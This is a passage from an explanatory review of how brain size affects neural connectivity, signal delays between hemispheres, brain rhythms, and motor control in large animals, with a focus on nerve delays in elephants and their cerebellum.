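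Puxeddu and colleagues found that links within hemispheres became more numerous in larger brains, as the trade-off reported by Assaf and colleagues would suggest, but Ardesch and colleagues found that they became sparser. The findings may conflict because primates differ from other mammals, or because the researchers divided the brain into regions differently. Ardesch and colleagues spaced their regions evenly over the cortex, whereas the studies of the larger collection divided each hemisphere into 100 regions according to where the traced fibres ended, and included regions beneath the cortex.

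Both methods give every species the same number of regions, which makes the networks easier to compare but means that each region covers more cortex in a larger brain. In the data of Ardesch and colleagues, a region covers on average about 0.11 square centimetres of cortex in the galago and 15.6 in humans. The human region is large enough to contain several distinct cortical areas, and the links among them are not counted.

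### Larger brains have more cortical areas

A cortical area, such as the primary visual cortex, is a patch of cortex with its own structure, connections and function. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports about 10 to 15 areas in small-brained species and nearly 200 in humans. Finlay notes that all mammals have primary areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement, and that larger brains mostly add "association" areas, which combine information from several sources.

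The number of areas grows much more slowly than the cortex. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, one hemisphere has about 105 square centimetres of cortex and 129 areas in the macaque, and about 973 square centimetres and more than 180 areas in humans. The human hemisphere therefore has nine times the surface but only about 1.4 times as many areas. The paper says this agrees with a theory in which the number of modules grows as the square root of the number of neurons, the rule that Braitenberg used for his compartments. The agreement is loose, because the rule would predict three times as many areas if neurons increased in proportion to surface. The two counts also come from different methods, and researchers may divide the same cortex more or less finely.

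Even a modest increase in areas creates many more possible links. A cortex with 129 areas has 8,256 pairs of areas and one with 180 has 16,110, so the number of links would have to almost double to keep the same density. But adding areas can also reduce the need for long links. Puxeddu and colleagues summarise an argument by the neuroscientist Jon Kaas that a more modular cortex places the neurons that need to interact closer together. This would partly make up for the smaller share of the cortex that each neuron reaches.

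When a human brain is divided into 50 regions per hemisphere, the average region contains at least three areas. Two regions count as linked if any area in one connects to any area in the other. Dividing every brain into the same number of regions may therefore make large brains look better connected, area by area, than they are.

### Differences among human brains

Comparing people with larger and smaller brains avoids the problem of matching species. Ringo and colleagues had predicted that larger brains would rely relatively more on links within each hemisphere, because links between hemispheres are long and slow and take more resources. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues tested this in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (2014) by splitting 138 adults into two equal groups by brain volume. The larger brains had 16 percent more volume on average, and they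 had 20 percent more traced fibres within the hemispheres but only 10 percent more between them.

Brain volume explained 59 percent of the variation in the number of traced fibres within the hemispheres and 9 percent of the variation in the number between them. The total count is not very informative, because the software started a fixed number of lines in each block of tissue, and larger brains have more blocks. The ratio of the two counts is a better test. It fell as brain volume rose, but volume explained only about 7 percent of its variation. The trend reversed among the 12 smallest and 18 largest brains, and the correlation was stronger only when these brains were excluded.

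Sex does not seem to explain the result, although most of the smaller brains belonged to women and most of the larger ones to men. The same difference between the two kinds of link appeared within each sex. It disappeared when the researchers compared large-brained women with small-brained men, whose brains were about the same size.

Two further checks support the prediction less than they seem to. In one, Hänggi and colleagues compared the volume of a slice of the callosum with that of the rest of the white matter. The slice was always five millimetres wide, so its volume grows only as fast as the callosum's area. In the other, they divided the callosum's area by brain size across species and found that the ratio fell in larger brains. An area divided by a volume falls whenever an object gets larger, even if its proportions stay the same. Ardesch and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing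 two areas. Overall, the human data show a modest tendency in the direction Ringo and colleagues predicted.

### What hubs do for integration and what they cost

Greater clustering in larger brains does not necessarily mean weaker integration. The six regions from the earlier example can have seven links in several arrangements, all with a density of 47 percent.

| Arrangement of seven links | Clustering | Average path length |
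|---|---|---|
| A ring of six regions, with one link across the middle | 0 | 1.67 |
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0.78 | 1.80 |
| One hub linked to all five others, plus two separate links among those five | 0.70 | 1.53 |

The hub network is far more clustered than the ring, yet its paths are shorter because any region can reach any other in at most two steps. The two triangles are only slightly more clustered than the hub network but have the longest paths. Clustering alone is therefore a poor measure of how easily information crosses a network.

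Real brains have hubs that link densely to one another, an arrangement called a rich club. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* describes a human rich club of 12 regions out of 82, which is involved in about 69 percent of all paths. The share is high partly because hubs have many links. In the macaque, *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex and Its Role in Network Communication* reports that 58 percent of the shortest paths between other regions pass through at least one member of the rich club. The figure for the matching regions was 50 percent in random networks whose regions had the same numbers of links, so the way the hubs are connected adds the other eight percentage points.

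The human rich club accounts for about 40 percent of the total communication cost, a measure that depends on the number and length of the fibres. *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome* reports that links between hubs in the rat are 1.25 times as long as links between ordinary regions and have 1.65 times the cost. Hubs also make a network fragile. If the hub in the six-region example fails, the other five regions split into three separate pieces, whereas the ring stays connected after the loss of any one region. Similarly, in simulations of the human network, damage to links between hubs reduces efficiency more than damage elsewhere.

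Heavy traffic through hubs can also cause congestion. Mišić, Sporns and McIntosh (2014), in *Communication Efficiency and Congestion of Signal Traffic in Large-Scale Brain Networks*, simulated signals travelling through the macaque network. Signals arrived faster than in random networks whose regions had the same numbers of links, but more were lost and fewer got through overall.

Hubs can preserve much of a large brain's integration, and the small rise in path length across mammals suggests that something is preserving it. Hubs do not seem to compensate completely in primates, since Ardesch and colleagues found rich clubs in primate networks but path length still increased with brain size. Path length also doesn't measure delay. A five-millimetre link and a ten-centimetre link each count as one step, so signals can take longer to arrive in a large brain than in a small one even when the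 number of steps is the same.

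## Signal delay in large brains

The delay on a nerve fibre is its length divided by the speed of the signal. A signal travelling at 4 metres per second takes 25 milliseconds to cover a 100-millimetre fibre between two parts of a human brain. In the same kind of fibre, it takes 2.5 milliseconds to cover 10 millimetres, which is closer to the distances in a rodent brain.

An axon's signal speed depends mostly on its thickness and whether it has myelin. In myelinated axons, speed is proportional to diameter. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) uses a round figure of 5 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter. Without myelin, speed rises only with about the square root of diameter, so an axon must be four times as thick to conduct twice as fast. The table applies the rule for myelinated axons to three thicknesses found in the human brain.

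| Axon diameter | Speed | Delay over 10 mm | Delay over 100 mm | Cross-section (thinnest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 micrometres | 4 m/s | 2.5 ms | 25 ms | 1 |
| 3 micrometres | 15 m/s | 0.7 ms | 6.7 ms | 14 |
| 10 micrometres | 50 m/s | 0.2 ms | 2 ms | 156 |

Estimating signal speed from an axon's thickness is rough, because speed also depends on how thick the myelin is, as Ruthig and colleagues note. Most published delays for large brains are calculated this way, because measuring an axon under a microscope is much easier than timing a signal in it.

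### The price of constant delay

Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, and signals still have to cross it in the same time. Each axon is twice as long, so its signal has to travel twice as fast, which requires an axon twice as thick. That quadruples its cross-section, so with the doubled length, the axon takes up eight times the volume.

Each axon has eight times the volume, but so does the whole brain, so the axon still fills the same fraction of it. Adding neurons causes the problem. If the larger brain has eight times as many, each with its own long axon, the axons together need 64 times the volume in a brain that is only eight times as large. The brain would have to grow to make room, which would lengthen the axons again. Finlay makes the same point about myelin, which speeds up signals but adds mass and so eventually worsens the delay.

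Wen and Chklovskii worked out the result for a simplified brain that consists only of long fibres. Each of its N neurons sends one fibre of diameter D across a brain of width L. The fibres have a total volume of about N·L·D² and the brain has a volume of about L³. Setting the two equal gives L = √N·D. If B is the speed per micrometre of diameter, a signal travels at B·D, and the delay is

L/(B·D) = √N/B.

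Fibre diameter cancels out of the formula for delay, because thickening every fibre speeds up the signals but widens the brain by the same factor. The formula gives a delay of 20 milliseconds for the 10 billion neurons of a human cortex and 0.6 milliseconds for the 10 million of a mouse cortex, although these figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. But real brains contain a lot of tissue that doesn't swell when the fibres thicken, so thicker fibres do reduce the delay somewhat.

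Long fibres that run through a local circuit can also slow it down by pushing its neurons apart. Wen and Chklovskii show that thickening the local connections cannot make up the lost time, because most of them have no myelin and gain speed too slowly as they thicken. They argue that brains have separate white matter because bundling the long fibres outside the gray matter keeps local circuits compact. Their theory predicts a cortex about one millimetre thick, which is roughly right for mammals.

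A brain can also reduce delay by shortening the route. Aboitiz and Montiel (2003), in *One hundred million years of interhemispheric communication*, argue that the corpus callosum evolved partly for this reason. Marsupials have no callosum, and many of the fibres linking their hemispheres detour through a bundle low in the brain. In large-brained marsupials such as kangaroos, some of these fibres take a shortcut to that bundle. In placental mammals, the callosum lies much closer to the upper cortex, so fibres that cross through it avoid the detour.

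### Repeated exchanges between the hemispheres

Ringo and colleagues based a theory of hemispheric specialisation on these delays in *Time is of the essence* (1994). Most fibres in the human corpus callosum are less than a micrometre thick. The researchers calculated that an average myelinated fibre connecting the temporal lobes on the two sides of the brain would take over 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way.

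A single crossing might be tolerable, but the delays add up when two groups of neurons have to pass signals back and forth until they settle on a joint answer. Ten crossings at 25 milliseconds each take a quarter of a second. If the groups were one centimetre apart in the same hemisphere, ten exchanges over equally fast fibres would take 25 milliseconds in total. Ringo and colleagues therefore proposed that the neurons for a detailed, time-critical task gather in one hemisphere. They expected tasks that use overlapping groups of neurons to gather in the same place, so that the hemispheres would become specialised. They predicted that elephants, whales and dolphins would also have highly specialised hemispheres because their brains are large.

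The argument applies only to tasks that need both many signals and a fast response. If a task needs few signals, the thickest fibres can carry them quickly. If it can wait, the delay does little harm, because a two-second decision leaves time for 40 round trips of 50 milliseconds each. Delays of this size could matter when a person catches a ball, but they can hardly explain why someone abandons a plan over a few hours.

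The temporal lobes are also an unfavourable example. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger* describes tracing studies in monkeys, which found that callosal axons from the prefrontal, parietal and temporal association areas are thinner than those from the primary areas for movement, touch and vision. The calculated delays are longer for the temporal areas than for the areas for movement and touch.

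Aboitiz and Montiel suggest that the difference arises because each hemisphere maps one half of the visual field, and the two maps have to join at the midline quickly enough to follow a moving object across it. In a comparison of six species from mouse to horse, the thickest callosal fibres of cats and dogs were thicker than their brain size would predict. This fits an explanation based on central vision, because cats and dogs have forward-facing eyes. But the same study found no regional differences in fibre thickness in the back part of the callosum, where primates do have them, so the division into fast sensory and slow association fibres may not hold for all mammals.

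Evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Ardesch and colleagues compared primates, Hänggi and colleagues compared people, and both found modest support for it. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* refers to a large comparison across mammals that found only partial support. A clear correlation between brain size and specialisation would not establish that delay was the cause, because the relatively small callosum of larger brains could favour specialisation even if signals crossed instantly. Dolphins, which have an especially small callosum, are a harder test of the prediction.

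### Crossing times from small brains to large ones

Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, examined callosal axons with an electron microscope in 14 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. The heaviest brain had 97 times the mass of the lightest. In every species, most axons were less than one micrometre thick. The researchers used the diameters to estimate how long signals take to cross between the hemispheres. The estimates ranged from 3 to 9 milliseconds for the axon at the 95th percentile of thickness, representing the fastest fibres, and from 11 to 38 milliseconds for the median axon.

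If all these brains had the same shape, a 97-fold difference in mass would mean a 4.6-fold difference in distance. The median times differ by a factor of about 3.5 and the fastest times by a factor of three, so thicker axons make up for some, but not all, of the extra distance. The fast fibres do only slightly better than the median ones in proportion, but much better in milliseconds, because their times differ by 6 ms across these brains and the median times by 27 ms. Milliseconds are the better measure if the receiving neurons combine signals within a fixed time, whatever the size of the brain.

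Caminiti and colleagues compared macaques, chimpanzees and humans in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009). Callosal axons were slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. Because the human brain also has longer connections, the expected delay between the hemispheres doubles from macaque to human, and the range of delays grows about threefold. With this wider range, signals that leave one hemisphere together reach the other further apart in time, so a neuron there may be unable to combine them.

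Wang and colleagues had found a similar division between fast and ordinary fibres across a much wider range of mammals in *Functional trade offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008). According to *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013), the 2008 estimates show that crossing time changes only a few-fold for the widest axons, while the average for all myelinated axons rises rapidly with brain size. The figures for the widest axons are not strictly comparable across species, because for most species they came from the ten thickest axons in a square a tenth of a millimetre across, but for the shrew, mouse and rat they came from the single widest axon observed.

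Very thick axons are rare even in large brains. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports maximum diameters of 9 micrometres in humans and 6.5 in a macaque, and the researchers found axons this thick only by searching for them. In random samples, only one bundle, which runs lengthwise within each hemisphere, had more variation in axon thickness in humans than in the macaque.

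Ventura-Antunes and colleagues calculated how the average delay in the whole white matter changes as the cortex gains neurons. Delay rises with fibre length and falls with fibre diameter, and diameter is the square root of cross-section. The exponent for delay is therefore the exponent for length minus half the exponent for cross-section:

- rodents: 0.701 − 0.318/2 = 0.542
- primates: 0.207 − 0.032/2 = 0.191

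With ten times as many cortical neurons, average delay becomes about 3.5 times as long in rodents and 1.6 times as long in primates. The rodent figure is close to the 3.2 predicted by Wen and Chklovskii's square-root rule. Delay grows less in primates, even though their fibres hardly thicken, because the fibres also lengthen very little. Both figures depend on uncertain estimates of fibre length and cross-section, and the primate data do not include humans.

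Direct timing of signals suggests a smaller effect of brain size. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reports experiments in which researchers stimulated one hemisphere of the rat brain and recorded the response in the other. The paper describes the crossing times as comparable to those measured in humans with magnetic stimulation and to those measured or predicted in monkeys. If so, the delay is barely longer in a human than in a rat. But the researchers timed arrival at the peak of the response, so their figure includes the time the receiving neurons took to respond. They also recorded from the motor cortex, which in primates has some of the fastest callosal fibres, so the result is better evidence about fast fibres than about median ones.

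### Brain rhythms and the fast minority

The neurons in a region tend to rise and fall in excitability together, and electrodes record this as a rhythm. A signal has more effect if it arrives while the receiving neurons are excitable, so the rhythm helps determine which signals a region can combine. Buzsáki and colleagues point out that mammals have the same set of rhythms, mostly at similar frequencies, even though their brain volumes span a 17,000-fold range. If distant regions in a larger brain still have to work within the same short cycles, the brain has to compensate for the longer distances between them.

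Gamma rhythms, at 30 to 80 cycles per second, show how much compensation this would take. At 40 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. The distance between the hemispheres is about 5 to 10 millimetres in a mouse and 70 to 140 in a human. At 5 metres per second, a signal would cross the mouse brain in 1 to 2 milliseconds and the human brain in 14 to 28, so in humans it could arrive a whole cycle late. To match the mouse's times, the human fibres would have to conduct at about 70 metres per second and be 14 micrometres thick.

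Buzsáki and colleagues propose that a few very thick axons could keep the timing roughly constant. The great majority of human callosal axons are less than 0.8 micrometres thick, but the thickest 0.1 percent can exceed 10 micrometres. Making every axon 10 micrometres thick would multiply the space they take up by more than 150. If only one in a thousand were that thick and the rest were 0.8 micrometres, the thick ones would add about 16 percent to the space.

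Some of the best evidence that long fibres coordinate rhythms comes from animals without an intact corpus callosum, the tract that joins the two hemispheres. Slow waves of electrical activity in the two hemispheres are normally synchronised, but they are largely independent in mice born without a callosum and in cats whose callosum has been cut. Within a hemisphere, slow waves travel from front to back at 1.2 to 7 metres per second in humans but only 0.02 to 0.1 in rats, so matching regions may be active at similar relative times in both species. This difference in speed is weaker evidence for the role of thick axons, because even a thin axon without myelin can conduct at around 1 metre per second. The rat's waves must therefore spend most of their time passing from cell to cell, and faster axons alone could not account for the difference.

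The constant frequencies are even weaker evidence. Local circuits generate gamma rhythms, so these rhythms could keep the same frequency in a large brain even if distant regions were badly coordinated. *The brain timewise*, a review of timing in the brain, summarises two explanations that Buzsáki and colleagues also mention: neurons and small circuits have built-in time limits, and muscles contract at similar speeds in all mammals. Neither explanation depends on signals between distant regions. Buzsáki and colleagues reply that the brain can change a rhythm when an animal needs it to, as with breathing, which ranges from one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 a minute in mice. But they concede that the rules that keep the other rhythms constant are largely unknown.

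Distant regions may also be able to synchronise without fast fibres. In simulations, groups of neurons with similar natural frequencies synchronised despite long delays, provided that at least three groups were connected in both directions. For example, a group halfway between two others can pull them into the same rhythm because its signals reach both at the same moment, however long they take. This works because a rhythm repeats, so a signal that arrives late for one cycle can still be on time for the next. A relay would not speed up a signal about an unexpected event, which does not repeat.

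### What a few fast fibres cannot carry

A timing signal can coordinate distant brain regions, although it contains very little information and can't convey what each region has computed. Some long-range axons come from inhibitory neurons, which quiet the cells they reach, and in rats these axons can be up to 3 micrometres thick. If such axons quiet two distant regions at the same moment, the cells in both become excitable again together. Each region can then do detailed work over short local connections, and the results are ready at about the same time.

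Detailed information has to travel on the thin fibres because there are so many more of them. A picture of a face, for example, depends on the activity of many neurons at once, and a thousandth of the fibres could transmit only a crude version of it. Ringo and colleagues had already limited their argument to tasks that need more capacity than the larger fibres have, so their conjecture is compatible with Buzsáki and colleagues' proposal. Fast fibres could keep the hemispheres of a large brain synchronized while detailed exchange between them remained slow.

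Buzsáki and colleagues note that if a brain grows without speeding up its signals, it has to allow more time to combine them. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, may be an example. Its theta rhythm runs at 6 to 10 cycles per second in rodents, 4 to 6 in carnivores and 1 to 4 in humans. Hippocampal neurons connect widely across it, so their axons have to lengthen as it grows, and Buzsáki and colleagues speculate that the longer delays slow the rhythm. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* reports a rhythm of about 2 cycles per second in the human memory system and interprets it similarly, as a slower rhythm that gives distant regions time to communicate while local activity stays fast. A cycle at that frequency lasts half a second, compared with an eighth of a second for a rat's theta rhythm at 8 cycles per second.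 Half a second is enough for ten round trips even with a delay of 25 milliseconds each way.

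## Elephants and the control of a large body with slow nerves

The longest signal paths in a large mammal run between the spinal cord and the feet. The body keeps moving while a signal travels, so a command that suited the body's position when it was sent may no longer suit it on arrival.

### Why late corrections destabilise

In feedback control, a controller measures an error and acts to reduce it. Suppose a pole sways back and forth once a second, and a controller pushes it left whenever it leans right. If the push comes a twentieth of a second late, the pole has hardly moved and the push still helps. If it comes half a second late, the pole has already swung to the left, and the push drives it further left.

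A delay of less than half a cycle can still cause trouble, because a push needs time to change the position of whatever it acts on. That typically takes a quarter of a cycle, so a delay of another quarter makes the correction half a cycle late. *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), a set of teaching slides from Automatic Control LTH at Lund University, expresses this limit as a rule of thumb. A loop with delay τ can correct only disturbances slower than about 1.6/τ radians per second, or 1/(4τ) cycles per second. The limit is 25 cycles per second for a delay of 10 milliseconds and about 1.4 for a delay of 180 milliseconds. A controller with a long delay can stay stable by pushing more gently, but it then takes longer to correct any error.

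### Balancing a stick

An object that tends to fall over also sets a minimum speed for the controller, which has to act before the fall has gone too far. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give a formula for the shortest stick that a person can balance upright. If the person responds only to the stick's tilt and speed of tilting as they were τ seconds earlier, the shortest possible length is

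L = (3/4)·g·τ²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is 29 centimetres. Doubling the delay to 0.4 seconds makes it four times as long, or 1.18 metres.

Short sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster. Suppose a stick is at rest with a tilt of 1 degree, and the hand below it does nothing for 0.2 seconds. By the same equations, the tilt grows to 1.3 degrees for a one-metre stick and 3.7 degrees for a 15-centimetre pencil. At the limiting length of 29 centimetres, it grows to 2.2 degrees, so balancing becomes impossible when the tilt grows by a factor of more than about 2.2 within one delay.

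Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 people who used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick. The participants' own reaction delay averaged 227 to 270 milliseconds, depending on the test. The equipment added about 122 milliseconds, and the researchers added up to 300 more. For 21 of the 27 people, the length of the shortest stick they could balance closely followed the square of the total delay. But everyone needed a longer stick than the formula predicts, probably because people misjudge the tilt and do not push with exactly the right force. In the theory, a 10 percent error in how strongly a person responds to tilt more than doubles the minimum length.

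A more sophisticated controller can do better than the formula, but *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) describes a limit that holds for every controller in its model. If a small tilt grows in proportion to e^(pt) and the delay is τ, then in the worst case the controller multiplies errors in seeing the stick by at least e^(pτ). With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this factor is about 2 for the one-metre stick and about 7 for the pencil. Only a shorter delay or a slower fall can reduce it.

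### Nerve speed from shrews to elephants

More, Hutchinson and colleagues (2010), in *Scaling of sensorimotor control in terrestrial mammals*, measured the conduction speed of the fastest leg nerves in six anaesthetised shrews and one Asian elephant, which stood and ate during the experiment. In the elephant, they stimulated the nerve behind the knee and tapped the Achilles tendon, 56 centimetres away, with a reflex hammer. They calculated the speed from this distance and the difference in the timing of the muscle's response.

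The signal travelled at 42 metres per second in the shrews and 70 in the elephant. Across these animals and nine other species with published data, speed scaled as body mass to the power 0.04 ± 0.03. The thickest axons were about 7 micrometres across in a shrew and 15 in an elephant. Elephant legs are about 100 times as long as shrew legs, so conduction takes more than 50 times as long.

Faster nerves would take up too much space. To match the shrew's delay, the elephant's axons would have to be 100 times as thick, with 10,000 times the cross-section. The elephant would also need a million times as many axons to serve each cubic centimetre of tissue with as many as the shrew has. The shrew's main leg nerve is 0.3 millimetres across, so the elephant's would have to be 30 metres across. More and colleagues also considered a more lenient case, in which the number of axons grows only with the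 body's surface area and the delay can grow with the duration of the animal's stride. By their formula, the nerve would still be 30 centimetres across.

Real elephants therefore have both longer delays and fewer axons per unit volume of tissue, which makes their sensation and muscle control coarser. The nerve conduction speed for elephants comes from one animal, but *Sensorimotor responsiveness and resolution*, a study of giraffes, found the same general trends with size and no special solution in giraffes either.

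### The rest of the delay

Nerve conduction accounts for only part of an animal's response time. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, estimated the whole delay for the stretch reflex of the calf muscle, from the start of the stretch to the peak of the muscle's response. This is the fastest reflex that mammals use in walking and running. Its path crosses a single synapse in the spinal cord and does not involve the brain.

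| Part of the delay | Scaling exponent | 5-gram shrew | 5-tonne elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing the stretch | 0 (assumed) | 0.6 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Conduction to the spinal cord and back | 0.30 | 1 ms | 70 ms |
| Crossing the synapse | 0 (assumed) | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Passing from nerve to muscle | 0 (assumed) | 0.9 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Activating the muscle | 0.21 | 1 ms | 25 ms |
| Building up to peak force | 0.20 | 6 ms | 95 ms |
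| Total, from a fitted curve | 0.21 | 10 ms | 180 ms |

The muscle accounts for most of the delay in both animals, so even instantaneous nerves would leave an elephant with a delay of more than 100 milliseconds. The muscle figures are also the least certain, because the elephant data cover only nerve conduction and the muscle delays are extrapolated from smaller species. More and Donelan are least confident in the figure for building up force, because a muscle may produce useful force before it reaches its peak.

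Larger animals also move more slowly, which gives them more time to respond. The share of each stride taken up by delay only roughly doubles across the whole range of sizes, a much smaller increase than More and Donelan had expected. By their formulas, at the speed where animals change from a trot to a gallop, the delay is about 10 percent of a stride in a shrew and 25 percent in an elephant. As a share of the time a foot spends on the ground, it rises from about 25 percent in the shrew to 60 percent in the elephant.

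By the Lund rule, a control loop can tolerate a delay of at most a quarter of a cycle. An elephant's fastest reflex could therefore barely correct a disturbance that repeats with every stride at that speed, while a shrew's is well within the limit. In a sprinting animal of about 200 kilograms, such as a large deer, the delay lasts as long as the foot is on the ground. If the deer steps into a hole, that leg cannot correct the error during the same step, and the other legs have to correct it afterwards.

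### What feedback alone can achieve

After a muscle reaches peak force, the limb or body still has to move to complete the correction. In *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020) call the time this movement takes inertial delay. Inertial delay is longer in larger animals because their muscles are weaker relative to the weight they move.

*Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of delay in computer models of two emergencies. In one, an animal trips and has to swing a foreleg forward by 30 degrees, and in the other it has to recover its balance after a push. The paper compares simple feedback with feedforward control, in which the animal makes a pre-planned movement without adjusting it along the way. The feedforward controller is an ideal case that applies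 full muscle force in one direction and then the other, with perfect timing. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same two body sizes.

| Emergency | Time available | Feedback | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip, 5-gram shrew | 60 ms | 65 ms | 17 ms |
| Trip, 5-tonne elephant | 630 ms | 1,190 ms | 480 ms |
| Push, 5-gram shrew | 67 ms | 75 ms | 21 ms |
| Push, 5-tonne elephant | 920 ms | 1,560 ms | 1,030 ms |

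Feedback was too slow in every case. Corrections had to be gentle to avoid overshooting, and a full correction took about seven times as long as the initial delay. In most cases they used only a fraction of the muscles' strength, so stronger muscles would not have helped much. Real animals recover from trips and pushes, so they must use something besides simple feedback. The models leave out several possibilities, such as springy limbs and more sophisticated control by the brain.

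### Moving more slowly

A slower animal has more time to respond within each step. According to More and Donelan, elephants' top speed is almost 90 percent lower than the trend among smaller animals predicts. *Visual feedback influences the consistency of the locomotor pattern in Asian elephants* puts that speed at about 7 metres per second. Even at that speed, the reflex delay takes up about half of the time a foot is on the ground, a similar share to a galloping shrew's.

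Moving slowly is a disadvantage when, for example, an elephant has to escape from danger. Delay may not be the main reason elephants are slow, though, because muscle strength and the stress on bones also limit how fast a heavy animal can run. Slow movement also does not help with events whose timing the animal does not control. More and colleagues give the example of a disease-carrying insect, which both a shrew and an elephant have to swat before it bites. An animal also cannot choose how fast gravity makes it fall, although a tall animal tips over more slowly, just as a long stick does, and so has more time to correct its balance.

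### Local reflexes and body mechanics

A reflex saves time by using a short path. In a demonstration that Leong and Doyle suggest, your hand looks blurred if you shake it in front of your eyes, but much sharper if you keep it still and shake your head at the same rate. The same eye muscles move your eyes in both cases. Following the hand depends on slow visual processing, whereas a fast reflex from the balance organs of the inner ear compensates for head movements.

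A short path can use only a little information and produce only a few responses. A stretch reflex in the leg opposes the stretch of its own muscle, whether or not that suits the rest of the body. Reflexes also have to be weak enough to stay stable despite their delay, which in an elephant is about 180 milliseconds even on the shortest path. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite a proposal that the brain's movement centres weaken reflexes to keep them stable, which would explain why animals develop tremors when an injury cuts off signals from those centres.

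Muscles and tendons can respond to a disturbance without any nerve signal. A tense muscle resists stretching immediately, like a spring, and cockroaches pushed sideways recover partly in this way, faster than any reflex could act. In a university press release, *Not so fast* (2018), Donelan suggested that small animals rely more on body mechanics and large ones more on prediction. One reason is that friction within the limbs of small animals quickly stops unwanted movement, whereas the heavy limbs of large animals tend to overshoot and swing back. The drawback of relying on mechanics is that the body's mechanical response is already set when a disturbance arrives. People stiffen their legs before landing on a soft floor, but this only helps if they have judged the floor correctly.

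### Prediction and the cerebellum

An animal can also compensate for old information by calculating what has happened since. If a leg was 10 degrees forward 100 milliseconds ago, and the brain has meanwhile sent a command that moves it 5 degrees further, the best estimate of its present position is 15 degrees. This requires an internal model, a learned representation of how the body responds to commands. The brain can then base its next command on this estimate instead of the delayed signal from the leg.

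People can learn to compensate for delays far longer than their own. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues describe experiments in which a robotic device delayed the sensations people use to stand upright. The body's own delay is 100 to 160 milliseconds, but with training people learned to balance with an additional 400 milliseconds. In 1993, Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum makes the predictions needed to compensate for delays, in the same way as a device that engineers use for this purpose.

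Prediction takes learning, neurons and time for computation. The time matters less to a large animal because its signals already spend longer in the nerves. Crossing a synapse takes about 0.7 milliseconds. In the time a signal spends in an elephant's leg nerve, it could cross almost 100 synapses, compared with about one or two for a shrew. An elephant can therefore do a good deal of computation before its response becomes noticeably slower.

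Errors in the internal model are a more serious problem. In one recent model of essential tremor, a common movement disorder in people, the tremor results from inaccurate compensation for delay. Prediction also cannot reveal a hidden hole before the foot reaches it, and can only improve the response once the first signal has arrived.

### Where the elephant's neurons are

If elephants depend on prediction, their unusual cerebellum might be part of the explanation. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that the African elephant brain has 257 billion neurons, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. That is about 45 cerebellar neurons for each neuron in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. The estimate comes from one adult male. The researchers counted the neurons in the right half of his brain and doubled the results.

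The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons. An earlier study using a different method estimated 7 to 8 billion, also well below the human figure. The elephant has about 10,800 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortical surface, compared with 80,000 in humans. The count of 5.6 billion is what the researchers expected for a cortex of this mass in the elephant's branch of the mammals.

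A larger brain does not necessarily have more cortical neurons to connect. Signals in an elephant's brain travel farther than in a human's, but they connect fewer cortical neurons.

*Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (Shah, Heise and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, confirms that elephants have a large cerebellum. It makes up an average of 22.3 percent of brain weight in African elephants and 19.1 percent in Asian elephants, compared with the 10 to 14 percent that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give for most other mammals. But Shah and colleagues weighed and scanned brains without counting neurons, and they rely on the 2014 count. The estimate that 97.5 percent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum therefore comes from half of one brain. A miscount of a few billion neurons would hardly change that percentage, but nobody knows how much it varies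 between elephants.

### Is the cerebellum large because of the trunk?

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the extra neurons process movement and touch in the trunk. The trunk has no bones or joints, so it can bend anywhere along its length, and Shah and colleagues report that it contains about 90,000 small bundles of muscle fibres. Predicting where its tip will go is presumably much harder than predicting the movement of a leg with a few joints. The trunk's length also makes it harder to control, because a signal takes nearly 30 milliseconds to travel two metres if trunk nerves conduct at the speed measured in the leg.

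The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The numbers of neurons in the cerebellum and cortex normally increase together, so the researchers infer that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons handle signals from outside the cortex, such as from the brainstem. They thought infrasound, the very low calls that elephants use over long distances, was a less likely explanation because echolocating bats, which also have unusual calls, have a relatively large cerebellum only because their cortex is small. But elephants may produce infrasound partly with the trunk, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

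Comparing African and Asian elephants does not settle whether the cerebellum is linked to fine trunk control. African elephants have two finger-like tips on the trunk and often pinch objects between them, whereas Asian elephants have one and tend to wrap the trunk around things. The cerebellum is a larger share of the African elephant's brain, but this is because the rest of the Asian elephant's brain is heavier. Shah and colleagues found that the cerebellum itself weighs almost the same in both, 978 grams in African and 977 grams in Asian elephants.

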